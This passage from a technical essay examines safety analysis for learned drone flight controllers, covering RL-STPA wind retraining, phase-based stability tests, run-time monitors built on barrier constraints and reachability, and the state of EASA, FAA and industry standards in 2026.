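Senczyszyn and colleagues traced the failures in wind to too little wind in training. They added training stages with increasing wind, each lasting 3 million steps. If there was one stage for each of the four windy conditions, the added training came to 12 million steps, or 60 per cent of the original training. In Qi and colleagues' terms, the unsafe control action was the developer's failure to provide wind during training.

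The paper omits the retraining results for lack of space, but in the earlier slides Senczyszyn and colleagues report that success rose from 55 to 95 per cent once training included wind. If both figures come from 20 runs, the improvement is very unlikely to be chance. It is good evidence that the method can find a weakness that training can fix.

The test is weaker evidence that the retrained drone is safe, because wind of 9 metres per second had become a training condition and the test no longer showed how the network handles something unfamiliar. A tester could keep some wind conditions out of training, such as a 7 metre-per-second side gust, and use them only for the final test. The slides do not show what happened to clearance, or whether the drone still did as well in calm air. The team would also need to repeat the take-off and landing tests.

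Training with more wind does not always help. In Huang's 8-metre-per-second test of the 27-gram drone, networks trained without wind crashed in 36 per cent of runs, compared with 58 per cent for networks trained among artificial vortices. The racing drone crashed least after training with simple gusts, and detailed simulations of real airflow brought no measurable improvement.

The slides and the later paper disagree about the original tests. According to the slides, the drone kept its minimum distance in calm air, but the paper says it did not. The slides also describe the wind for the 55 per cent result as "heavy", while the paper calls it medium. The paper is probably more reliable because it shows the recorded paths and gives wind speeds, but the two accounts should agree on whether the controller met its first safety requirement.

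In a companion paper, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process* (March 2026), Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues applied perturbation tests to landing. Combining disturbances increased failure rates by up to 60 per cent for controllers without suitable training. This suggests that testing wind and tree layout separately, as the obstacle study did, could miss the worst cases. If the two effects were independent, three trees in a wind of 9 metres per second would cut success to about 50 per cent (0.90 × 0.55). The true figure could be lower, because a drone between two trees has no room to drift. No independent team appears to have published a replication of RL-STPA or a reply to it by early December 2026.

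### From functions to phases

The traditional analysis has three parts and so does RL-STPA, which makes the change easy to miss.

| Traditional subsystem | Closest RL-STPA phase |
|---|---|
| Navigation | Take-off and navigation |
| Obstacle avoidance | Obstacle avoidance |
| Stability control | None |
| None | Landing |

The phases in the RL-STPA drone study are navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing. This list adds landing to the subsystems and leaves out stability control. Phases divide the flight by time rather than by software function, and stability control works from take-off to touchdown, so it is part of every phase rather than a separate one.

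Dividing the analysis by mission phase helps because an analyst can tell when a drone is landing without knowing anything about the network inside it. A fault's effect also often depends on the phase. NASA's hexacopter could hover with one failed rotor but could not turn a corner, a difference that is hard to express in a list of subsystems. Landing merits separate analysis because false landing detection brought down two of Amazon's drones and Aurora's air taxi.

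But the phases overlap, because obstacle avoidance is a function that a drone may need while it climbs, cruises or lands. The RL-STPA study tests avoidance on a flight from one side of a tree to the other, which does not resemble the vertical climb in which two of Amazon's drones caught cables. An analyst who treated avoidance as one of three phases could easily leave the climb without an avoidance test.

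The handover from one phase to the next can also go wrong. RL-STPA's obstacle test starts at a fixed distance from the tree, but in a real mission the drone arrives there in whatever state the previous phase left it, perhaps tilted, fast or off course. The chance of completing the mission is

$$P(\text{take-off})\times P(\text{avoidance after that take-off})\times P(\text{landing after both})$$

A tester can measure the second and third terms by saving the drone's state at the end of several hundred take-offs and starting the avoidance tests from those states. Tests that start from an idealised position do not measure these terms.

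The missing subsystem matters because a drone can have a high success rate despite poor stability. A run in which the drone lurches to 55 degrees beside a tree and recovers counts as a success, just like one in which it hardly tilts. When a run fails, the failure may be attributed to "not enough obstacle avoidance" when the network chose a good path but could not keep the drone level enough to follow it. Fixing that would require different training for attitude control. A larger penalty for coming close to trees might make the problem worse by encouraging sharper turns.

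### Stability tests for every phase

A designer can fill the gap by asking, for each phase, when the network's corrections to the drone's attitude would be unsafe. The table gives examples, with suggested figures that the designer would adjust to the drone.

| Phase | Unsafe control action | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off | The network does not counter a gust that tips the drone just above the ground | Apply gusts of different lengths during the first 2 metres of the climb |
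| Obstacle avoidance | Corrections come so late that the drone rocks from side to side next to a tree | Delay the motor commands by 10, 20 and 40 milliseconds |
| Obstacle avoidance | The network uses so much thrust to swerve that it can't stay level | Lower the maximum thrust in steps to 1.1 times the drone's weight |
| Delivery | The network overcorrects once the parcel has gone | Remove the parcel's weight at once while the drone is tilted |
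| Landing | The network keeps trying to level the drone after one leg has touched down, and tips it over | Land on slopes of 5 and 10 degrees |
| All | The network turns a tumbling drone further over | Start at tilts of up to 90 degrees, with the drone already rotating |

Much of this has been done before. *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) provides ready-made simulations of wind, shifting payloads, rotor faults and delayed control, along with controllers for comparison. *RoVerFly* (2025) tests a learned controller by disturbing the drone's position and motion at the start of a hover and measuring how it recovers, including with a 200-gram load hanging from a 1-metre cable. Eschmann and colleagues switched their network on in mid-air, so it had to infer how the drone responds before the drone fell. The same test would suit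 a delivery drone that changes controllers between phases.

For the gusts, a tester can use a standard shape from aircraft certification, which Huang also used:

$$w=w_m\,\sin^2\left(\frac{\pi s}{d_m}\right)$$

The wind $w$ rises smoothly to its peak $w_m$ and falls back to zero over the gust length $d_m$, and $s$ is the drone's distance into the gust. In an 8-metre-per-second wind, a 5-metre gust passes a hovering drone in 0.6 seconds and a 50-metre gust in about 6. The short gust tests how fast the network reacts, and the long one tests whether the drone has enough thrust to hold its position.

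Besides success, the tester should record measures such as the largest tilt, the time the drone takes to become level again, the height it loses, and the share of the flight in which a motor is at its limit. Huang ends a run as a crash when the tilt exceeds 60 degrees and also records how often thrust reaches its maximum. Thrust never reached its maximum in 6,750 runs with learned controllers on the racing drone, so they had power to spare. These measures are particularly valuable when runs are few. If the drone succeeds in all twenty runs at each of two wind speeds, but its largest tilt rises from 25 degrees at one to 50 degrees at the other, it is approaching a limit that the success rate doesn't show.

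A landing should meet all its limits at once. Jiang and Yang count a landing as safe only if six things are acceptable: position, vertical speed, horizontal speed, pitch angle and the contact of each leg. If each condition holds in 98 per cent of landings, all six may hold together in as few as 88 per cent. RL-STPA's half-metre delivery limit covers only position, so a drone could meet it while landing at an angle that breaks a propeller.

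If the network sets the motor speeds directly, it never outputs a stability command, but the analyst can still calculate one from the speeds. Each rotor's speed determines its thrust, and the thrusts determine the torque. With the mixer matrix given earlier, the roll torque is the left rotor's thrust minus the right rotor's, times the arm length. If the left rotor produces 1.4 newtons and the right 1.1, on arms of 22.5 centimetres, the network is rolling the drone to the right with about 0.07 newton metres. The torque alone does not show why the network is doing this, since a drone also has to roll to move sideways. But a torque that increases a tilt already beyond 60 degrees is hard to justify, and a program can find every such moment in the recordings.

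Wind and payload tests cannot replace sensor tests. GS and colleagues tested a controller that steered a simple simulated robot to a goal and failed in 2.9 per cent of runs. With random errors in its actions, scaled to 10 per cent of their range, it failed in 3.0 per cent. Errors half that size in its observations raised the failure rate to 39 per cent. A drone is a different machine, but the result is a good reason to add noise to the gyroscope and velocity readings before concluding that a controller tolerates disturbances.

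### Choosing what to test, and STPA-RL

Testing every combination soon requires a lot of computation. Five wind speeds, four delays, three payloads and four levels of motor power in three phases make 720 conditions, or 32,400 flights at 45 runs each. That is still feasible in simulation. If a flight takes 500 steps, the total is about 16 million steps, fewer than the original training in RL-STPA took. But a few more sensors or obstacle types would multiply the number again, and Senczyszyn and colleagues suggest that future versions should concentrate on the riskiest conditions instead of testing a fixed grid.

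Reinforcement learning could do that searching. *STPA-RL* (Chang, Kwon and Kwon, 2024) already uses it to help look for loss scenarios in a conventional system, in this case the doors along a railway platform. Despite the similar name, RL-STPA is a different method, which analyses a learned controller.

The program can open or close the train door. It knows the door's position (four possibilities), whether the train is stopped, ready to leave or moving, and whether something is in the doorway. Together with the two commands, these conditions make 48 combinations, half of them hazardous. Chang and colleagues rewarded the program for safe commands during 1,000 training episodes. They then ran it for another 1,000 and saved the events before each hazardous command, which gave 38 loss scenarios. In one, the train is stopped and the door is opening. The train then becomes ready to leave, but the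 program commands the door to open again instead of closing it.

Failure to close the door before departure was the most frequent hazard, at 38 per cent of the total, although most of the hazardous combinations involved closing the door on a person or object. Chang and colleagues suggest using these frequencies to decide which hazards to address first. That is risky because the frequencies reflect the mistakes of a partly random learning program, not those of a real door controller. An analyst could also check all 48 combinations by hand. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs testing on larger systems.

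For a learned drone controller, the searching program would instead choose the wind, delay and payload, and earn a reward when the drone tilts too far or comes too close to a tree. The drone's network would stay fixed during the search, so every failure would be one that the deployed controller can produce. As with the programs that arrange boxes to defeat PX4-Avoidance, the failure rate during the search would not indicate how often the drone fails in normal use. The analyst could replay each failed flight, removing the disturbances one at a time until the drone survives.

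## Run-time monitors around a learned controller

Even a long search for failures can miss the combination of gust, delay and payload that makes a drone crash. Designers can add a run-time monitor, a separate component that checks the network's commands in flight and overrides unsafe ones. The analyst then examines the monitor, without splitting the network into parts or interpreting its weights. The monitor can be short, conventional code that engineers know how to specify and test.

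A monitor adds an AND gate to the fault tree, which gives less protection when the network and the monitor can fail from the same cause. Suppose the network gives a dangerous command on one flight in 1,000 and the monitor misses one such command in 100. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous command gets past the monitor on one flight in 100,000. But if a tenth of the dangerous commands come from a sensor error that also makes the monitor miss them, the rate rises to about 11 in 100,000. The choice of sensors can therefore matter more than the quality of the monitor's code.

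### Switching or filtering

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes monitors by how they intervene. A switching monitor passes on the network's commands unchanged until the aircraft nears a limit, then substitutes a backup, such as a pre-planned manoeuvre. A filtering monitor alters each command only as much as safety requires.

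Either kind of monitor can hand control back as soon as the danger has passed, but control may then alternate rapidly between it and the learned controller. A latched monitor keeps control until the drone meets a set condition. For example, it might take over when the drone tilts past 45 degrees and return control only after the drone has stayed within 10 degrees of level for two seconds.

Switching is easier to explain and test, but the backup must be able to control the drone from whatever state the network has left it in. A conventional controller that keeps running while the network flies the drone is prone to integral wind-up, so the monitor should reset the integral when it switches.

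Filtering disturbs the mission less but needs a model of how the drone responds to each command. The model is fairly simple to build if the network outputs a velocity, as the one on Dutta and colleagues' drone did. It is much harder to build if the network sets motor speeds, because a change in motor speed first rotates the drone and tilts its thrust, and only then changes its velocity and distance from a wall. For an end-to-end network, switching to a conventional autopilot is often more practical.

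### The closest safe command

A filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step. Hobbs and colleagues give it as

$$u_{act}=\arg\min_{u}\,\|u_{des}-u\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad BC_i(x,u)\ge 0\ \text{ for every } i$$

Here $u_{des}$ is the desired command from the network, $x$ is the state of the aircraft, and $u_{act}$ is the command the filter sends. Each $BC_i$ is a barrier constraint, which limits how fast the aircraft may approach one boundary. If the desired command satisfies every constraint, the filter passes it on unchanged.

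To write a constraint, the designer chooses a quantity $h$ that is positive when the drone is safe and zero at the limit. For an obstacle, $h$ can be the spare distance, meaning the distance to the obstacle minus the required 25 centimetres. The constraint is then

$$\dot h+\alpha(h)\ge 0$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the spare distance changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function that equals zero at the limit. A simple choice is $\alpha(h)=kh$, with $k$ equal to 1 per second. If the drone approaches the obstacle at speed $v$, the spare distance shrinks at that speed, so the constraint becomes $v\le kh$.

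When the drone is 2 metres from the limit, it may approach at no more than 2 metres per second. The cap falls to 1 metre per second when 1 metre remains and to zero at the limit. If the network commands a faster approach, the filter substitutes the closest speed allowed and leaves sideways motion unchanged. For example, if the drone is 2 metres from the limit and the network commands 5 metres per second north towards a wall and 3 east, the filter sends 2 north and 3 east.

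The calculation assumes the drone can change speed instantly. A drone flying at 5 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, needs 2.1 metres to slow to 2 metres per second, but it has only 2 metres. The filter therefore has to act earlier. Hobbs and colleagues give the similar example of an aircraft that is exactly at the minimum separation from another but closing too fast to avoid a collision. They require the safe set to contain only states from which some available command can keep the aircraft safe.

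The speed cap can meet this requirement if the designer chooses $k$ to suit the drone's braking ability. A drone that follows the cap exactly has to decelerate at $kv$. With $k=1$, that is 5 metres per second squared at 5 metres per second, which is this drone's limit, and twice that at 10 metres per second. Halving $k$ brings the deceleration at 10 metres per second within the limit, but the drone may then fly that fast only with at least 20 metres of clearance. Delays, gusts and heavy parcels require further margins, as they do in a stopping-distance calculation.

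Sometimes a filter also has no safe command to choose. Suppose another drone is descending from above at 3 metres per second with 1 metre to spare, and a cart is below with 1 metre to spare. With $k=1$, the upper constraint requires a descent of at least 2 metres per second and the lower one allows at most 1. No vertical speed satisfies both, which resembles the conflict that Amazon's MK30 encountered in February 2025. The designer has to decide beforehand what the monitor should do in this case, such as try to escape sideways.

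A filter also does not plan routes. If the network keeps steering the drone straight at a wide wall, the filter slows the drone almost to a stop in front of it. The drone may then hover there until its battery runs low, so the mission fails even though the filter prevented a collision.

### When the monitor reads the same sensor

Now suppose that the distance sensor overstates the distance by 1 metre. The drone has 2 metres to spare, but the monitor calculates 3 and allows 3 metres per second. The network uses the same sensor and keeps commanding 5 metres per second. If the drone follows the cap exactly, it crosses the 25-centimetre limit after 1.1 seconds, still approaching at 1 metre per second. It hits the obstacle 0.3 seconds later at 0.75 metres per second, when the monitor's log would still show 75 centimetres to spare.

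The filter solved its equation correctly, so a proof that the code implements the equation would not have prevented the crash. A designer could subtract the largest plausible sensor error from every reading. With an error of 1 metre, however, the drone would stay 1.25 metres from every obstacle even when the sensor was accurate, and could not use a gap narrower than 2.5 metres plus its own width. Adding a second sensor that relies on a different physical effect requires less clearance, for the same reason as in landing detection.

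### A formation flight with three layers of protection

Hobbs and colleagues applied STPA to a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network trained with PPO would fly a full-size aircraft into formation behind a piloted lead aircraft. The candidates for the test aircraft were the X-62, an experimental jet derived from the F-16, and a Learjet modified for research. A safety pilot would be on board, and a test engineer would switch the network on and off.

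The network's commands would pass through a filter that enforces a minimum distance from the lead aircraft and a geofence. An envelope monitor outside the filter would track quantities such as airspeed, roll and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). If one of these passed its limit, the monitor would switch control to the safety pilot, who could also take over at any time.

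Four of the six hazards in the analysis concern the flight: too little separation, loss of control, leaving the permitted airspace, and a manoeuvre violent enough to injure the pilot or overstress the aircraft. The other two are failing to keep the test data and failing to carry out the planned operations. These also matter for the monitors, because a monitor that intervenes needlessly can ruin a test without endangering anyone.

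The analysis treats the filter as a controller that can give unsafe commands of its own. The table shows some examples.

| Unsafe control action by the filter | Loss scenario | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| It sends a command that breaks the minimum separation | A position report is wrong | Check inputs against their history and the aircraft's limits, and alert the pilot if they are unreasonable |
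| It sends an unsafe speed | It sends feet per second to a component that expects knots | Use the units and format that the receiving component expects |
| It sends a command that exceeds the envelope monitor's limits | The aircraft is outside the conditions the filter was designed for | Design the filter to keep the aircraft separated and inside the geofence without exceeding those limits |
| It corrects the network too late | The calculation overruns its time slot | Find a solution within part of the slot |
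| It sends no correction when one is necessary | No safe command exists | Alert the pilot |
| It sends no correction when one is necessary | The crew switch it back on when the aircraft is already too close | Check the separation first and warn the crew |

The unit error would be severe, because a component that read 300 feet per second as 300 knots would fly the aircraft 69 per cent too fast. The third row shows that monitors can interfere with one another. If the filter commanded a hard turn to avoid the lead aircraft, the envelope monitor might switch control to the pilot halfway through the turn.

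In the scenario most similar to the overstated distance, the network and the filter both act on a wrong estimate of the aircraft's state. Hobbs and colleagues require the safety pilot to compare the instruments with the view outside. This check is independent because what the pilot sees outside does not depend on the position sensors. They also assume daylight, clear weather and no other traffic nearby except a camera aircraft.

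Seven of the study's 16 requirements for the filter's output involve the safety pilot or the test engineer, usually by alerting them. A delivery drone has no one on board, so software would have to take over their jobs. For example, "alert the pilot if no safe command exists" might become "climb to a height that the last scan showed to be clear, or land if there is none". The analyst would then have to determine when this new control action is unsafe.

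The filter does not account for some dangers. Hobbs and colleagues leave it to the pilot to avoid the lead aircraft's jet wash, the turbulent air behind its engine. They use penalties to train the network to avoid jet wash, but the filter could still steer the aircraft into it while preventing a collision. A drone filter that considers only solid obstacles could similarly steer the drone into another drone's downwash.

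Hobbs and colleagues give no rates for missed dangers or false alarms and leave the acceptable values to the design process. They describe the tables as work in progress. The study shows that STPA can produce specific requirements for a monitor before anyone builds it, but not how well such a monitor would work.

### Flying through a narrowing canyon

A monitor that assumes the worst possible gust at every moment keeps the drone away from obstacles but may override the network most of the time. In an August 2026 paper, Hadjiloizou and colleagues tried to reduce these overrides by estimating the disturbance during flight. Their small Crazyflie drone flew between two lab walls that gradually closed in. The walls deflected air from the propellers, so the disturbance grew as the gap narrowed.

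Their monitor uses reachability analysis, which calculates every state that the drone could reach over a short period. From a set of possible states $\mathcal X_t$ and a command $u$, one step gives

$$\mathcal X_{t+1}=A\mathcal X_t\oplus Bu\oplus\mathcal W$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ describe how the drone moves, $\mathcal W$ contains the disturbances considered possible, and $\oplus$ adds every member of one set to every member of the other. The software represents the sets as zonotopes, symmetric shapes defined by a centre and a list of directions. Adding two zonotopes only requires adding their centres and joining their lists, so the calculation is fast enough to run in flight.

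A command passes only if the set of reachable states touches no obstacle and lies inside the set of states from which the drone could return to where it is now. If either condition fails, a conventional controller, a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), provides the command instead. The network, which continues to learn during the flight, skips that training step.

To estimate $\mathcal W$, the software compares each measured state with the state its model predicted and records the difference as a disturbance. A simple regression model uses the recent states, commands and disturbances to predict the mean and standard deviation of the next few disturbances. The bounds are the mean plus or minus three standard deviations.

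A tighter bound on the disturbance lets the monitor accept commands it would otherwise reject. Suppose a command would move the drone 5 centimetres towards a wall that is 12 centimetres away. If the disturbance could push it up to 10 centimetres further, the drone might travel 15 centimetres, so the monitor rejects the command. If the learned bound is 4 centimetres, the drone can travel at most 9, so the monitor accepts the same command.

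Hadjiloizou and colleagues made five flights with fixed worst-case bounds and five with learned bounds. For each 2-centimetre square of the canyon, they calculated the share of commands that the monitor classified as safe. Averaged across the squares, this share was 25 per cent with fixed bounds and 63 per cent with learned ones. The conventional controller took over for long stretches near the narrow end with fixed bounds, but mostly for brief moments with learned ones.

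This is good evidence that the network kept control more often, but weak evidence about safety, because a monitor that approved everything would score 100 per cent. The paper does not report how often the real disturbance exceeded the learned bounds, which would be more informative. If disturbances were independent and followed the predicted normal distribution exactly, about one in 370 would fall outside the bounds on each axis, or roughly one every seven seconds at the drone's 50 steps per second. Most of these would be harmless, but bounds of this kind do not guarantee safety.

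Inside the canyon, the target also moved only 5 centimetres at a time, at most once every ten seconds, and only after the drone had settled. A motion-capture system supplied the drone's true position, and the monitor ran on a laptop-class processor off the drone, so the experiment did not test the monitor with an inaccurate position estimate or on a small flight computer. The model assumes small tilts, and Hadjiloizou and colleagues say that the method, as it stands, does not account for an abrupt push.

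The network was trained to minimise the difference between its commands and those of the backup controller, so the experiment does not show that it could outperform the controller it learned to imitate. The monitor also contains a model that learns in flight, which makes the monitor less restrictive but more complex and therefore harder to analyse.

The mathematics of a monitor also needs checking. To find the states from which the drone could return, the software has to shrink a set to allow for every possible disturbance. One definition in the paper requires only that at least one disturbance be acceptable, which would make the set too large and the test too lenient. This is probably a misprint, since another definition in the paper requires every disturbance to be acceptable, but an analyst should confirm which one the code uses.

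### Coverage of the three functions

Monitors work best when a limit is easy to state, the drone can measure how close it is to that limit, and a safe response takes effect in time. Navigation, stability control and obstacle avoidance meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Function | What a monitor can enforce | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Geofence, height and speed limits | A wrong position estimate, or a wrong destination inside the fence |
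| Obstacle avoidance | Minimum distance from detected obstacles | A cable that the sensors do not detect |
| Stability control | Limits on tilt and rotation rate | A fast tumble, lost thrust, or a slow oscillation within the limits |

Navigation limits are the easiest to monitor, because a geofence does not depend on how the network chose its path and the drone usually has several seconds to stop. Obstacle avoidance is the next easiest. A filter would help when RL-STPA's drone passed trees too closely in calm air, if the lidar measured the distance correctly. It would help much less in an 18-metre-per-second wind that the drone lacked the thrust to resist.

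Monitors cover stability control poorly because a bad command can take effect in a tenth of a second. Suppose a network wrongly commands the largest possible roll torque on the 468-gram drone that Dao and colleagues simulated. With ideal motors, the drone would reach a 45-degree tilt in 0.11 seconds. If a monitor reversed the torque at that instant, the drone would turn another 45 degrees before the rotation stopped. A 20-millisecond delay in reversing the torque would raise the final tilt from 90 to about 127 degrees, leaving the drone partly upside down.

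Limiting the rotation rate earlier would help, but it might also block a sharp swerve needed to avoid a branch. Switching to a conventional attitude controller can rescue a tumbling drone only if there is enough height and thrust, and a drone 2 metres above a garden may hit the ground before it recovers. The envelope monitor in Hobbs and colleagues' design benefits from a reduced flight envelope, which leaves the pilot room to recover.

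A monitor can disrupt even a network that is working correctly. Eschmann and colleagues' network infers how strongly a drone responds from the effect of its own commands. If a filter halves a command and the network doesn't receive the changed value, the network could respond as if the motor were weak and issue a larger command next time. The designer should give the network the command that the drone actually carried out, and repeat the perturbation tests with the monitor switched on.

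### Standards and rules in late 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules for AI. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) distinguished AI that assists people, AI that cooperates with them under their oversight, and advanced automation with little or no human intervention. A delivery drone that flies itself would most naturally fit in the last group.

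EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover assistance and cooperation, and supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that EASA had yet to answer the comments it received or publish a second proposal, which will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

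Reinforcement learning and advanced automation appear in a draft concept paper that EASA (2026) opened for comment in June. The paper is guidance, so it does not yet bind drone manufacturers. EASA suggests that authorities ask for the intended function and operating limits of any AI system, and for evidence from normal, abnormal and borderline conditions. It also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The accident at Wallsend supports this warning.

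The main industry standard, which the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are preparing jointly, is also unfinished. According to their slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue will cover only supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service. It will also exclude the two highest of aviation's five assurance levels, A and B, which apply to functions whose failure would be catastrophic or hazardous. The standard will not cover reinforcement learning until the second issue.

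The first issue, due in June 2026, has been delayed to the end of the year. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the document as a draft in late October, and gave June 2027 as the target for a report on its gaps for reinforcement learning. The first issue would not cover the canyon drone, because its network and its disturbance model both learn in flight, and either alone would exclude it.

In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a strategy, not a rule. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which keeps adapting and may get worse. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, it holds the designer responsible for meeting the requirements. Developers have to consider the conditions a system will meet over its whole life. They also have to assure each update,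 which limits how often they can issue one. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research that ended in 2024, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems.

Manufacturers can use a published standard for the monitor, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), which was written with drones in mind and remains active. It describes four components around the unproven function: an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. The safety assessment determines how rigorously engineers must develop these components. One of the standard's worked examples is a neural network that controls a drone's flight, both within and beyond the operator's sight.

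ASTM intends this arrangement to let manufacturers update the unproven function after certification with few changes to the approval. That could greatly reduce the work that retraining requires, since the analysis of the monitor would stay valid. The team would still have to check that the new network does not drive the drone into states from which the recovery function cannot save it.

If a network controls the motor speeds, the recovery function has to keep the drone upright, hold or leave its position, and land. In practice, this takes a conventional autopilot developed to the required assurance level. A manufacturer that replaces its autopilot with a single network may therefore have to keep the old autopilot on board and retain its navigation and stability analyses.
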